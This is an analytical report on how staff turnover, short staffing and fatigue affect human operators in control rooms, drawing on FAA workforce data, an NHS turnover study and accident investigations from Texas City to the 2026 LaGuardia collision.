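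Stevens Adams and Hannigan interviewed 13 of the Vermont utility's operators at two sites. The operators said that an expert could take in many readings quickly, knew what would happen when a particular breaker opened, and could write a safe sequence of switching steps during an emergency. They said a first-class operator, the highest of their four grades, would be comfortable sketching part of the network from memory, but someone two grades lower could not. On average, they said a person becomes an expert 4.7 years after reaching first class.

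The operators' interview answers explain why an experienced recruit from another company isn't a full replacement. Knowledge of electricity, equipment and safety transfers to another control room, but knowledge of the local system does not. Local knowledge includes many small exceptions that nobody may have written down, such as a breaker that sticks in cold weather. The interviews recorded what operators believed about expertise, and the researchers planned a simulator experiment to compare experts with others.

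Crews also develop shared habits. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* analysed what operators said to one another during a simulated emergency to work out how well they understood the situation at each point and which mental models they were using. Much of a crew's understanding is therefore spoken aloud, and colleagues who know each other well may notice when a remark doesn't fit. A new arrival may not yet know which remarks need an answer. Earlier work with Vermont operators found that their situation awareness relied on crews in the field, so a veteran's departure may also end useful working relationships outside the room.

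Staff shortages can leave controllers with no one to check their work. In The Citizen's *Air traffic control alarm*, South African controllers said a second controller would normally watch for missed instructions but was often absent because of understaffing.

Turnover reduces the share of experts even when every post is filled. If operators leave at random, a newcomer replaces each one at once, and becoming an expert takes eight years, then the share of experts equals the chance that a newcomer stays eight years. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen night crew of three has no expert.

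| Operators leaving each year | Share with at least eight years' service | Night crews with no expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 18% |
| 20% | 17% | 58% |

Managers can improve on random shift assignments by pairing new operators with experienced ones, but at the highest turnover rate a room of 15 has only two or three experts to share among all its shifts. Managers would not see the problem from a headcount, since all three rooms are fully staffed.

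### Turnover and deaths in English hospitals

The strongest evidence that separates the effect of losing experienced staff from that of the staff shortage that usually comes with it is from hospitals. In *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts*, Moscelli, Mello and colleagues (2024) studied 148 trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, from 2010 to 2019. They linked payroll records for 236,000 nurses and 41,800 senior doctors to deaths within 30 days of admission.

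The study compared each hospital trust with itself over time to see whether deaths were higher among patients admitted just after a month in which unusually many staff had left. This rules out explanations based on differences between trusts that last all year, such as size, location or a budget deficit. The study also adjusted for the number of nurses and doctors employed, so the result should not simply reflect a smaller staff.

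| | Nurses | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Average share leaving each month | 2.35% | 2.45% |
| One standard deviation more | 1.21 points, about 20 people per trust | 1.89 points, about 7 people per trust |
| Extra deaths per 100,000 admissions | 35 | 14 |
| Relative increase in deaths | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Extra deaths per 100,000 emergency admissions | 52 | 19 |

The paper also gives relative increases of 8.89% and 3.56%, but these come from an arithmetic error. Trusts averaged 2,690 deaths per 100,000 admissions, so 35 more is an increase of 1.3%. This is a small effect, given that it takes about 50% more nurses leaving than in an average month, but across millions of admissions it would mean many deaths.

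Turnover was not significantly linked to deaths or readmissions among patients admitted for planned treatment. Moscelli and colleagues attribute this to the higher risk that emergency patients face. The result is also consistent with the idea that departures do the most harm where staff have to notice a problem and respond quickly, which would make the finding more relevant to control rooms.

When the researchers averaged turnover over the previous nine months, its link with deaths was almost twice as strong, but over twelve months it was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Newcomers may have learned the work by then, or the longer averages may have been too imprecise to show a link. For senior doctors, the link appeared only in trusts where few of them usually left. The researchers suggest that an unexpected departure disrupts such places more. Many control rooms have small,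 stable crews, so departures may affect them in the same way.

The study cannot prove that departures caused the deaths. The researchers adjusted for season only by quarter, so something that changes from month to month, such as a flu outbreak, could have caused both. Hospitals can hire temporary nurses within days, but a control room cannot bring in an agency dispatcher who knows its network. Losing the same share of staff might therefore do more harm in a control room, though automation would correct some of the newcomers' small errors.

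### Can some turnover help?

Moscelli and colleagues warn that bringing turnover close to zero might be "counterproductive", but their results give little support for this. The link between nurse turnover and deaths was about as strong in trusts with low turnover as in those with high turnover, so there was no sign that departures helped where turnover was already low.

In one of their checks, there was a hint that some departures are harmless. Death rates were slightly lower in months when more senior trainee doctors moved on. The researchers suggest that this is because teaching hospitals, which have more trainees, also have better facilities. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the study compared each trust with itself. Trainees move between hospitals on a planned schedule, so their replacements may arrive at once, and the moves may also tend to fall in healthier months.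 The nearest equivalent in a control room is a planned retirement, which managers can predict and hire for years ahead. The FAA's yearly forecasts of retirements have been only about 5% too high on average.

Long service may also make operators less alert to danger. Like the watchers in the vigilance experiments described earlier, a veteran may come to expect nothing unusual and dismiss an odd reading that a newcomer would ask about. This is a plausible reason to have some new people in every crew, but we can't infer from those experiments how twenty years in the job affects an operator's alertness.

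The effect of turnover probably depends as much on who leaves as on how many leave. Losing a cynical operator who had stopped reporting faults may do little harm compared with losing the person who trained everyone else. Some experts leave the desk but stay in the organisation. Promotions and transfers to other jobs made up about a quarter of the losses from the US controller workforce between 2010 and 2024, and a former controller who now supervises the room can still answer operators' questions.

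Years of service are an imperfect measure of the expertise a control room loses when an operator leaves. Stevens Adams and Hannigan cite research showing that long experience in a field does not by itself produce expert performance, and the operators in their study said that expertise comes partly from exposure to many kinds of events. An operator with twenty quiet years may have handled fewer emergencies than a colleague with six years and regular simulator training.

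## Does short staffing make air traffic control less safe?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has unusually detailed records for testing whether a shortage of operators weakens their oversight, including pay data on every controller and counts of how often aircraft come closer together than its rules allow. Since 2010, the number of controllers has fallen, overtime has risen greatly, and many controllers have worked a schedule that badly shortens their sleep. But close calls were no more common in 2023 than before the Covid-19 pandemic, and outside researchers have not had the data to compare short-staffed facilities with fully staffed ones.

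### Fewer controllers and more overtime

The FAA calculates a staffing standard for each of its 313 facilities, the number of controllers needed to cover every position on a day busier than 90% of the year. A National Academies committee that analysed the FAA's workforce data for Congress found that 31% of facilities were more than 10% below their standard in 2024. Between 2010 and 2024, the workforce, in full-time equivalents, shrank by 13% while traffic grew by 4%. Overtime per controller rose by 308%. The yearly hours below are calculated from the changes and percentages the committee published.

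| Per full-time controller | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular hours worked | about 1,760 | about 1,680 |
| Regular hours spent controlling traffic | about 900 | 790 |
| Overtime hours | about 40 | about 170 |
| Overtime share | 2% | 9% |

A typical controller went from working about five extra eight-hour shifts a year to about 21. The FAA's own overtime rate for 2024 is lower, at 7.1%, probably because it divides by all paid hours, including leave. The committee could not explain why fewer people handled more traffic while spending less of their regular time controlling it. FAA officials suggested that smoother traffic flow had made controllers more productive, but the committee had no way to test this.

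The trend also depends on the starting year. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028* compares 2025 with 2000, when traffic peaked. Traffic fell 16% over that period, while the number of controllers and trainees fell only 3%, so by this comparison the system looks better staffed than it was in 2000.

Between 2010 and 2024, the shortage shifted toward the busiest and most complex facilities. By the committee's counts, about 29% of facilities nationwide were staffed more than 10% below standard in 2010, and the share was almost the same in 2024. But among the busiest and most complex facilities, it doubled from 19% to 38%. Controllers at these facilities have the most to watch, and newcomers there take the longest to qualify.

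### The 2-2-1 schedule, day by day

Shift schedules are part of the problem, along with long hours. Many American controllers have worked a rotation called the 2-2-1, or "rattler", which consists of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and one midnight shift. The table uses the start times in the National Academies' example and assumes eight-hour shifts. Its sleep figures come from a 1995 study, reported by the FAA panel of sleep scientists, in which 95 controllers at the Miami centre kept daily logs.

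| Day | Shift | Time off beforehand | Average sleep beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:30–21:30 | about 80 hours | about 8 hours |
| 2 | 13:30–21:30 | 16 hours | about 8 hours |
| 3 | 07:00–15:00 | 9.5 hours | about 5 hours |
| 4 | 07:00–15:00 | 16 hours | about 5 hours |
| 4 to 5 | 23:00–07:00 | 8 hours | 2.4 hours |

Each change of shift moves the working day earlier, against the body clock, and the last change is the worst. A controller who gets up at 05:30 on the fourth day and sleeps 2.4 hours that evening will, by the end of the midnight shift, have been awake for 23 of the previous 25.5 hours. Later surveys found that controllers slept slightly longer before the midnight shift, 3.3 to 3.5 hours on average, which is still less than half a normal night.

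The 2-2-1 schedule lets controllers fit five shifts into less than five days, get a long weekend and share the night work. The panel disputes years of reports that called the schedule popular for these reasons, citing an FAA survey from 1999 and 2000 that more than 4,000 controllers answered. Controllers on the 2-2-1 complained most often about short gaps between shifts, and respondents most often preferred schedules that kept them on the same shift for weeks or months. The survey also found that 36% said they had fallen asleep at the wheel when commuting for a midnight shift.

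Some FAA experiments found that controllers performed no worse on the 2-2-1 than on other schedules, which may help explain why it lasted. The panel objects that the experiments compared the 2-2-1 only with schedules that were also likely to cause severe fatigue, such as five nights in a row.

The schedule was still common in January 2024, when 69% of the 21,118 midnight shifts began on the same day that the controller had finished a day shift. The FAA has since required longer rest and planned to end the rotation in 2026, but it is unclear from its workforce plan that year whether it has done so.

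### Hours worked and rules broken

The panel had ten weeks to do its work, and its analysis of FAA records was a quick check for signs of trouble. In its introduction, the panel describes its data as 700,000 reports of work hours and days off from January 2024, but its analysis used 340,584 records for that month and 747,177 for the first ten weeks of the year. The larger set covers 10,363 controllers.

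About 74% of the controllers averaged 40 hours a week or less, and the remaining 26% averaged between 40 and 60. Four-fifths of their runs of consecutive working days lasted five days or fewer, and 18% lasted six.

The few exceptions were extreme. In ten weeks, 442 shifts began after less than eight hours off, and 192 of these after less than four. One controller appeared to have a 50-minute break between two eight-hour shifts. Another worked all 70 days, almost always at night. The panel knew of no error or accident connected with any of these cases, and warned that the records do not explain why they happened.

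The FAA later checked its 2024 schedules and found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules. They included too little time off between shifts, more than six working days in a row, and weeks without the required 30-hour break. Ten thousand controllers work roughly two million shifts a year, so this is about one violation for every 500 shifts. But the FAA counted violations in schedules posted in advance. Overtime, sick leave and storms change those schedules, so the number controllers experienced could be quite different.

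Managers published many schedules that broke the rules. They draw up schedules by hand, and most of them record the result in software that, according to the FAA, is designed to prevent only a few kinds of violation. The agency bought a better program in 2010 and tried it at two centres, but dropped plans to use it more widely in 2017 after the controllers' union objected that it was full of bugs and incompatible with the controllers' contract. The National Academies could not tell whether poor software, too few controllers or both had caused the violations.

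### Overtime where there are enough controllers

The National Academies' committee had hoped to use overtime to measure strain. FAA officials regard overtime above 2% at a facility as a possible sign of understaffing. If the staffing standards are right, overtime should be low at facilities that meet them and high at those that do not. The table shows the overtime share in two groups of facilities.

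| Staffing compared with the standard | Mid-sized, 2010 | Mid-sized, 2024 | Busiest, 2010 | Busiest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15% above | 0% | 7% | 1% | 7% |
| Up to 5% above | 2% | 11% | 4% | 10% |
| More than 15% below | 4% | 11% | 4% | 12% |

Overtime was generally higher where staffing was lower, but it rose everywhere. By 2024, even facilities with far more controllers than the standard required were using over three times the amount of overtime that worries the FAA.

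The committee also calculated the correlation between facilities' fill rates and their overtime shares. A correlation of −1 would mean that overtime fell in perfect step as the fill rate rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The committee reports −0.403 in its text and −0.358 in its table, and does not explain the difference. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in overtime that is associated with staffing, only 16% or 13%. The relationship is stronger at the 21 centres that control aircraft between airports, where the correlation is −0.593 and the share is 35%.

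The control tower at Columbus, Ohio, shows how a facility can have enough controllers and still rely on overtime. Between 2019 and 2024 its traffic fell by 8% and its number of certified controllers rose by 3%, but overtime rose from 12.5% to 15.4% of hours. The FAA compared the tower's schedule with the most efficient one its software could produce. The tower scheduled 27 controllers on a Monday and 187 shifts over a week, compared with 18 controllers and 139 shifts in the efficient schedule. The extra 48 shifts are equivalent to a week's full-time work for nearly ten people.

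Local managers and union officials negotiate how many controllers each shift should have, and the FAA does not appear to require them to aim for efficiency. Managers at Columbus also added people on peak days beyond the agreed numbers and allowed more leave than the local agreement required. Controllers complained of compulsory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on their overtime days. Time spent controlling traffic fell from 4 hours 37 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes a shift.

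Columbus was one of 71 facilities where the committee found that traffic had fallen, staffing had improved and overtime had still risen, by 82% on average. At the 82 facilities where traffic rose and staffing fell, overtime increased by 138%, so shortages probably add to overtime. Both averages include only facilities where overtime went up, so they overstate the general rise. The committee had no records of individual shifts, so it could not show that wasteful scheduling was the cause at the 70 facilities besides Columbus.

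The reason for a sixth shift makes little difference to a controller's sleep, so someone at Columbus can lose as much rest as someone at a facility with real vacancies. But hiring more people would not help Columbus much if its managers kept scheduling them the same way.

### Have close calls become more common?

Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and the FAA records a loss of separation when two aircraft handled by one of its 21 centres come closer than that. The centres recorded 1,026 losses in 2023, compared with an average of 1,221 a year from 2017 to 2019. The rate per million operations fell by 17%, from 10.33 to 8.59, although it rose slightly between 2022 and 2023. The most serious runway incursions, which nearly end in a collision, were about as frequent in 2022 and 2023 as before the pandemic.

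Accidents linked to air traffic control are too rare to show whether short staffing makes it less safe. Between 1990 and 2012, investigators named air traffic control as a contributing factor in 66 fatal accidents, about three a year, mostly involving private aircraft. The committee found no airline, cargo, tourist or charter accident between 2012 and 2024 that directly implicated controllers. That period ends just before the collision near Washington in January 2025.

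These figures are evidence against a large, nationwide decline in safety, but they are poor evidence on whether a short-staffed facility is more dangerous than it would be with a full crew. Equipment, procedures and traffic patterns also changed over the period, and improvements in any of them could have hidden the effect of tired controllers. The FAA can also respond to a shortage by slowing traffic. The 19 largest facilities that are at least 15% below the staffing standard handle 27% of commercial flights but account for 40% of delays, according to the National Academies. Large airports have more delays for other reasons too, but part of the shortage's effect is probably to delay passengers rather than make them less safe.

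Controllers report that fatigue contributes to errors. In a 2012 NASA survey, 18% had been involved in an operational event in the past year, and 56% of those, or about one in ten of all respondents, thought fatigue had played a part. However, they were judging their own fatigue afterwards, and the 2-2-1 schedule would have tired many of them even at a fully staffed facility.

Short staffing could also cause errors even when no one is tired. When traffic builds up, a supervisor with enough people opens another position or gives the controller an assistant. Without enough people, one controller has to keep working combined positions. The risk is particularly hard to manage at night. After the first 90 minutes of a midnight shift, or from 01:30 if that is later, the rules allow a facility to combine all its positions under one controller so that others can rest. If one controller calls in sick,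 the rest can be left with no proper break and more traffic to handle. The FAA panel did not have figures on how often this happens.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to know who was on duty at each close call, which positions were combined and how much rest the controllers had had. The FAA has much of this information, including radar data on risky situations and confidential reports from controllers. In 2014, an earlier National Academies committee asked the FAA to link such data to staffing and give researchers access. The FAA did collect and analyse more data, and increased staffing in some towers as a result, but it kept the work internal. The 2025 committee therefore concluded that the effects of staffing levels on fatigue and safety "remain unproven empirically".

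Losses of separation are probably common enough to test whether short staffing increases them. The centres average about 49 a year each. If seven of them were short-staffed and this raised their losses by 20%, they would record about 410 a year instead of 340, while chance alone would usually shift the total by only 20 or so. Researchers could detect an effect of that size, though they would still have to adjust for differences in traffic. Serious runway incursions are much rarer, so a similar test of those could easily miss a real effect.

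### The dispute over how many controllers are enough

The FAA and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), have disagreed about which standard to use to judge whether a facility is short-staffed. In its traditional method, the FAA starts with forecast traffic, estimates how long a controller needs to handle each aircraft, works out how many positions must be open, and adds an allowance for leave, training and other duties. The collaborative method, which the FAA developed with NATCA, starts with a survey of facility managers.

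The National Academies' committee found weaknesses in both staffing methods. In the traditional method, the FAA had not updated its estimates of time per aircraft for at least ten years and may have allowed too little time for training. The collaborative method probably allowed too much time for work away from traffic, which would inflate its staffing targets. The committee lacked the safety data to show that either method produced the right number of controllers. It still preferred the traditional method, largely because the FAA has to hire about three years ahead and that method can forecast needs.

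One argument is that the shortage of controllers came from how the FAA hired and placed them, rather than from its method for calculating how many it needed. Between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers that the method called for, partly because of government shutdowns and the pandemic. Controllers were also unevenly distributed. About 30% of facilities were more than 10% above their staffing standard, but of the 218 controllers who transferred out of those facilities each year, only 45 went to facilities more than 10% below theirs.

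The controllers' union, NATCA, rejected the report the day it appeared. *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (NATCA, 2025) called the traditional method the root cause of the crisis and put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers. Adding these to the 10,800 certified controllers the union counted gives 14,600, almost exactly the collaborative target of 14,633, so the size of the shortage depends on which method is used. The root-cause claim is weak because the FAA never hired as many people as the traditional method required. But the union had reason to object that the committee had endorsed a method it could not validate.

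NATCA also stated that more than 41% of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week. That would be 60 hours a week, or 120 in a two-week pay period. The committee found that only 6% of time sheets from the first nine months of the 2024 fiscal year showed 96 hours or more, and the FAA panel found that only 26% of controllers averaged more than 40 hours a week. Many controllers may have worked a 60-hour week at some point, but 41% cannot have been doing so regularly. Long hours were concentrated at a few facilities. At nine of them, more than a fifth of time sheets reached 96 hours, and one of the nine had 27% more staff than its standard required.

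In May 2026 the FAA replaced the collaborative target of 14,633 with one of 12,563, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026).

| Standard | Controllers required | Certified, April 2026 | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative target | 14,633 | about 11,000 | 75% |
| FAA target, 2026 | 12,563 | about 11,000 | 88% |

The new target roughly halved the shortage without adding any controllers. The smaller availability factor described earlier appears to account for most of the cut, about nine-tenths if the target is proportional to it. The union told FLYING, an aviation magazine, that it had not been involved in developing the plan.

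The FAA cites the National Academies in support, saying they found its older models "valid and sound". That overstates the findings of the committee, which could not establish that either method was accurate.

The plan also argues that better scheduling could close the rest of the gap by raising the time controllers spend on traffic from about four hours in an eight-hour shift to more than five. A 25% increase would more than cover a shortage of about 12%. But controllers have not averaged five hours in any year since at least 2008, when they averaged 4.68, and the FAA's guidance for its staffing models treats five as the maximum for a facility's yearly average. Some of the extra time might come from idle shifts like those at Columbus, but at a busy facility it would more likely come out of training, other duties or the breaks that help controllers stay alert.

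### Hiring and working conditions in 2026

The FAA hired 2,235 trainees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the most in its history (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*). More than 1,300 people graduated from its academy in the same year. Certification takes years, so these recruits will do little to fill the present vacancies, which number about 1,560 under the new target.

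Some recruits never reach a control room. The FAA lost 400 to 500 trainees during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026). That is equivalent to a fifth or more of the 2,028 it had hired in the previous year. Washington Examiner's *Shutdown wiped out hundreds of FAA controller trainees, compounding staffing woes* (2026) describes trainees trying to manage without pay while some prepared for expensive moves to new facilities. Since February 2026, the Department of Transportation's inspector general has been investigating high failure rates in training.

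The FAA is also paying experienced controllers to delay retirement, with a lump sum of 20% of basic pay for each extra year they work. Nearly 400 controllers and supervisors took the offer in 2025, which cost $12.3 million, or about $31,000 each. Some would have stayed anyway, since only 24% of controllers retire in the first year they can.

Information on working conditions in 2026 is weaker than the hiring data. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* that more than 400 self-identified FAA controllers warned that the system was at a breaking point. They are less than 4% of certified controllers and chose to come forward, so they cannot represent the whole workforce. They criticised the union as well as the FAA, which suggests that the union's statements may not reflect all controllers' complaints.

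In November 2026, a communications equipment failure stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, as Truthout's *FAA Ground Stop Was a Failure That Was Decades in the Making* explains. In a separate disruption that month, the FAA held flights bound for Chicago O'Hare on the ground for about an hour and a half at the start of the Thanksgiving travel period because the facility that guides arriving aircraft was short of controllers.

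In March, two senators had put that facility's staff at 77 controllers against a target of 102, according to AVweb's *Staffing Shortage Prompts Ground Stop at Chicago O’Hare*. The FAA's plan lists similar figures for September 2025, with 76 certified controllers against a target of 100. It also lists 42 others who had qualified elsewhere and were still learning Chicago's airspace. Counting them, the facility had 118 people and looked overstaffed against its target.

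## What have accident investigations found about tired or short-handed crews?

Nobody has yet linked the FAA's counts of close calls to who was on duty and how rested they were. Accident investigators look for this link one event at a time, reconstructing a failure minute by minute from recordings, logs and interviews. They can sometimes show how a tired operator or a short-handed crew let it happen.

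Fatigue leaves no physical trace, so investigators have to infer it. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used interviews, phone records and work schedules to reconstruct the local controller's previous 72 hours. That period is long enough to reveal a run of short nights but far too short to reveal burnout.

### Asleep on duty

The clearest evidence of fatigue comes from two cases in which nobody was hurt. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty for months, mostly on the night shift. Their job was to watch a running reactor and respond to anything abnormal. The NRC found out through a tip rather than a malfunction.

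Night work and boredom probably made the Peach Bottom operators sleepy, but they don't explain why sleeping on shift went on for so long. Shift supervisors had slept too, or had tolerated it, and the NRC held the company's management responsible as well as the operators. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million in 1988, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. The case is weak evidence about how much sleep loss a crew can stand, but better evidence that a control room can lose much of its human protection without any effect on the plant's output.

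In March 2011 a controller fell asleep while working alone in the tower at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, and airliners landed without contact with him. He had 20 years' experience and was on his fourth overnight shift in a row, according to Plane & Pilot's *Getting A Few Winks*. AVweb's *NTSB Cites FAA For Controller Fatigue* reports that the NTSB attributed the incident to lack of sleep, the successive midnight shifts and the FAA's scheduling practices. The pilots landed because a controller elsewhere wrongly told them they could treat the airport as one without a tower.

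Fatigue was easy to establish in this case because the controller admitted that he had slept. Most tired operators stay awake but perform somewhat worse, which leaves investigators with much less evidence.

### Texas City: fatigue among many other causes

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a distillation tower pumped liquid in for about three hours without letting any out, until the tower, which should have held a few feet of liquid, held about 158 feet. Liquid then escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited.

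The console operator had to notice that more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it, but his instruments made this hard. The level gauge covered only about the bottom ten feet of the tower and showed a slowly falling level once the liquid had risen past that range. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The flows in and out appeared on different screens, so he would have had to compare them himself.

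The control-room operator was running three process units alone, a job the refinery had previously split between two people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, found in its 2007 report that he had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. His supervisor had left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody qualified took over. The lead operator who began filling the tower overnight had gone home about an hour before his shift ended, and the written handover contained very little information for the day crew.

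The board concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the operators' judgement and problem-solving. This fits the laboratory findings on sleep debt and the behaviour of the operator, who concentrated on the tower's pressure and did not work out why it was rising. But a rested person with the same misleading gauge might have made the same mistake. In most earlier start-ups, crews had also filled the tower beyond the gauge's range, without disaster. The board identified other causes too, including poor training, cost-cutting, an outdated vent system and the decision to put trailers full of workers close to the unit. Without the trailers, the same error would probably have killed far fewer people.

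Texas City had a tired operator, an understaffed console and a poor handover on the same morning. Investigators made a good case that each mattered, but they could not show how much each contributed.

### Marshall and the 2003 blackout: crews without the right training

An oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan, on July 25, 2010. Controllers in Edmonton did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. A planned shutdown had been about to begin, so they expected the pressure to fall. When alarms showed that more oil was entering the line than leaving it, an analyst for the leak-detection software blamed a bubble in the pipe, a common and harmless cause of the same alarms. The controllers accepted this explanation and restarted the line twice to fill the supposed bubble. These restarts released about 81% of the spilled oil. The controllers learned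 of the leak when someone from a local gas company telephoned.

The controllers detected the signals but misunderstood them, and three successive shifts kept the same wrong explanation. A new crew might have been expected to question it, but each outgoing crew passed on the bubble theory along with the alarms. The controllers also broke a company rule that required them to shut the line down if they could not explain such alarms within ten minutes.

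In its 2012 report, the NTSB attributed the delay to inadequate training, including a lack of training in working as a team. The "fatigue" in its statement of probable cause refers to the slow cracking of corroded steel. The NTSB did not list tiredness or a shortage of staff among the causes, though tiredness may have played some part, since the first restart took place in the middle of the night. Having more operators with the same training might not have shortened the delay, because they might have agreed with one another.

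The blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut off an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, is a similar case on a far larger scale. At the Ohio utility where it began, the alarm software had failed that afternoon without the operators realising. They had to notice, without any warning on their screens, that transmission lines were failing one after another, and then cut off some customers before the remaining lines overloaded.

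The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) later used the findings of the joint American and Canadian task force to justify new training rules. According to FERC (2010), the task force found that some operators had not been adequately trained to recognise and respond to emergencies, which contributed to their loss of situation awareness and their failure to declare an emergency "while operator intervention was still possible". The task force also found that inadequate training was a common factor in this blackout and earlier ones. It recommended teaching operators to recognise when their automation was behaving abnormally.

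The blackout happened on a weekday afternoon, so the operators were not fighting their body clocks as they would have been at four in the morning. The blackout and the Marshall spill show that a crew can lose track of a system without being exhausted or short-handed. An investigator who finds that an operator was tired therefore has to consider whether a rested one with the same training would have done better.

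### Washington, January 2025: one controller, two positions

On January 29, 2025, an airliner landing at Reagan National collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter's route passed close to the runway's approach path. The tower controller pointed out the airliner to the helicopter crew, who replied that they could see it and would keep clear. Investigators concluded that the crew were looking at a different aircraft, KTVZ reported. The controller had to notice, at night, that the helicopter was flying towards the airliner its crew had promised to avoid.

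Nine people were on duty, five in the tower and four on a break, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). One controller was working combined positions, handling landings and takeoffs as well as the helicopters passing through, and his workload rose, fell and rose again.

| Time before the collision | Aircraft he was handling | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
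| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 1½ minutes | 12 | 5 |

He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and had considered asking for a second controller. A helicopter then left the area, and he carried on. In the last three minutes, his radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7. In the last two, he spent 60% of the time talking or listening to aircraft, mostly to crews other than the two that collided. If the positions had been staffed separately, he would have had seven airplanes at the end, and a colleague would have had the five helicopters.

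An automatic conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the key words. He did not warn the airliner or order either aircraft to turn. The tower's alert went off often, and it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. In an NTSB presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) raised the concern that controllers had become desensitised to it. In signal detection terms, they may have learned to require more evidence before acting.

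The NTSB concluded that the tower supervisor could have separated the positions at any time that night and that a staff shortage was not the reason he didn't. It also judged that the traffic justified separate positions, and that a dedicated helicopter controller might have given the helicopter crew an earlier and more useful warning.

The positions had been combined since 15:40, before that supervisor took charge, and investigators could not establish why. According to NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Presentation* (2026), the tower's rule on the helicopter position loosened from "must be open" in 2016 to "should normally be decombined" in 2024. The tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined positions. On the day of the accident, the helicopter position had its own controller for only about 80 minutes.

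The NTSB defines fatigue narrowly, as impairment from too little sleep, long waking or the body clock, and treats the effects of workload and long monitoring separately. By that definition, it found fatigue unlikely in the controller, the assistant and the supervisor, the three tower staff it examined. There is some doubt about the controller. He had been awake for almost 16 hours, and on the one recent night for which he gave a bedtime, he had slept for roughly five to six hours. He considered five enough, but that is weak evidence that it was. On the other hand, he had just had two days off, and at 20:48 the body clock still helps most people stay alert.

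The NTSB was more critical of the supervisor's alertness. He had been off duty for three days, but that evening he had worked various positions for more than four hours, including over two as supervisor. The union agreement says controllers should not be required to work more than two hours without a break, but supervisors have no such protection. The NTSB cited a 1989 simulator study in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after 90 minutes on the task, and concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert and vigilant. This is much like a vigilance decrement, which earlier rest days cannot prevent. The Washington Times (2026) reported that after the crash he remembered only one of the five helicopters in the area.

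The assistant's role was to watch for conflicts. When the alert sounded, she was writing down what the helicopters were doing, a task the NTSB thought could have waited. She normally managed traffic flow and was there to complete the minimum monthly hours needed to stay certified for the position. According to records, she had not worked the helicopter position in the previous month.

The tower's errors are only part of the probable cause. The NTSB put the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first, followed by the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors that led this crew to fly above the route's maximum height. The high workload of the combined positions was another cause. Better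 staffing might have prevented the accident, but so might a route a little farther from the runway.

### LaGuardia, March 2026: two controllers and a busy night

Just before midnight on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026).

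Cooper (2026), in *LaGuardia controller who cleared fire truck to cross runway*, reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the controller cleared a jet to land at 23:35:07 and cleared a fire truck to cross the same runway at 23:37:04, when the jet was half a mile from the runway. He may have forgotten the landing clearance he had given less than two minutes earlier. He soon recognised the error and shouted for the truck to stop, but one of the firefighters said he didn't realise at first that the call was for them.

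Two controllers were in the tower. One was in charge of the shift and also handled ground traffic, but he was busy with a plane that had abandoned two take-offs and declared an emergency. The other therefore covered both the ground and runway radio frequencies, according to Good Morning America. AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026) reports that delays had pushed traffic after 22:00 to more than double the scheduled level, and that a dozen flights had landed since 23:00.

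The number of controllers matched the schedule, and two is usual for a night shift there. The FAA made two the minimum in 2018, after several controllers working alone had fallen asleep. A minimum set for that reason doesn't ensure enough staff to handle a stormy evening's delayed flights and an emergency at the same time.

There is little sign so far that fatigue played a part. The controller had about 18 years' experience and had been on duty for less than an hour. Two days after the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the agency had no indication of fatigue, though it has often raised concerns about the midnight shift (KIOS, *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles*, 2026). Time on duty does not show how long the controller had been awake, so the final report will also need to cover his sleep.

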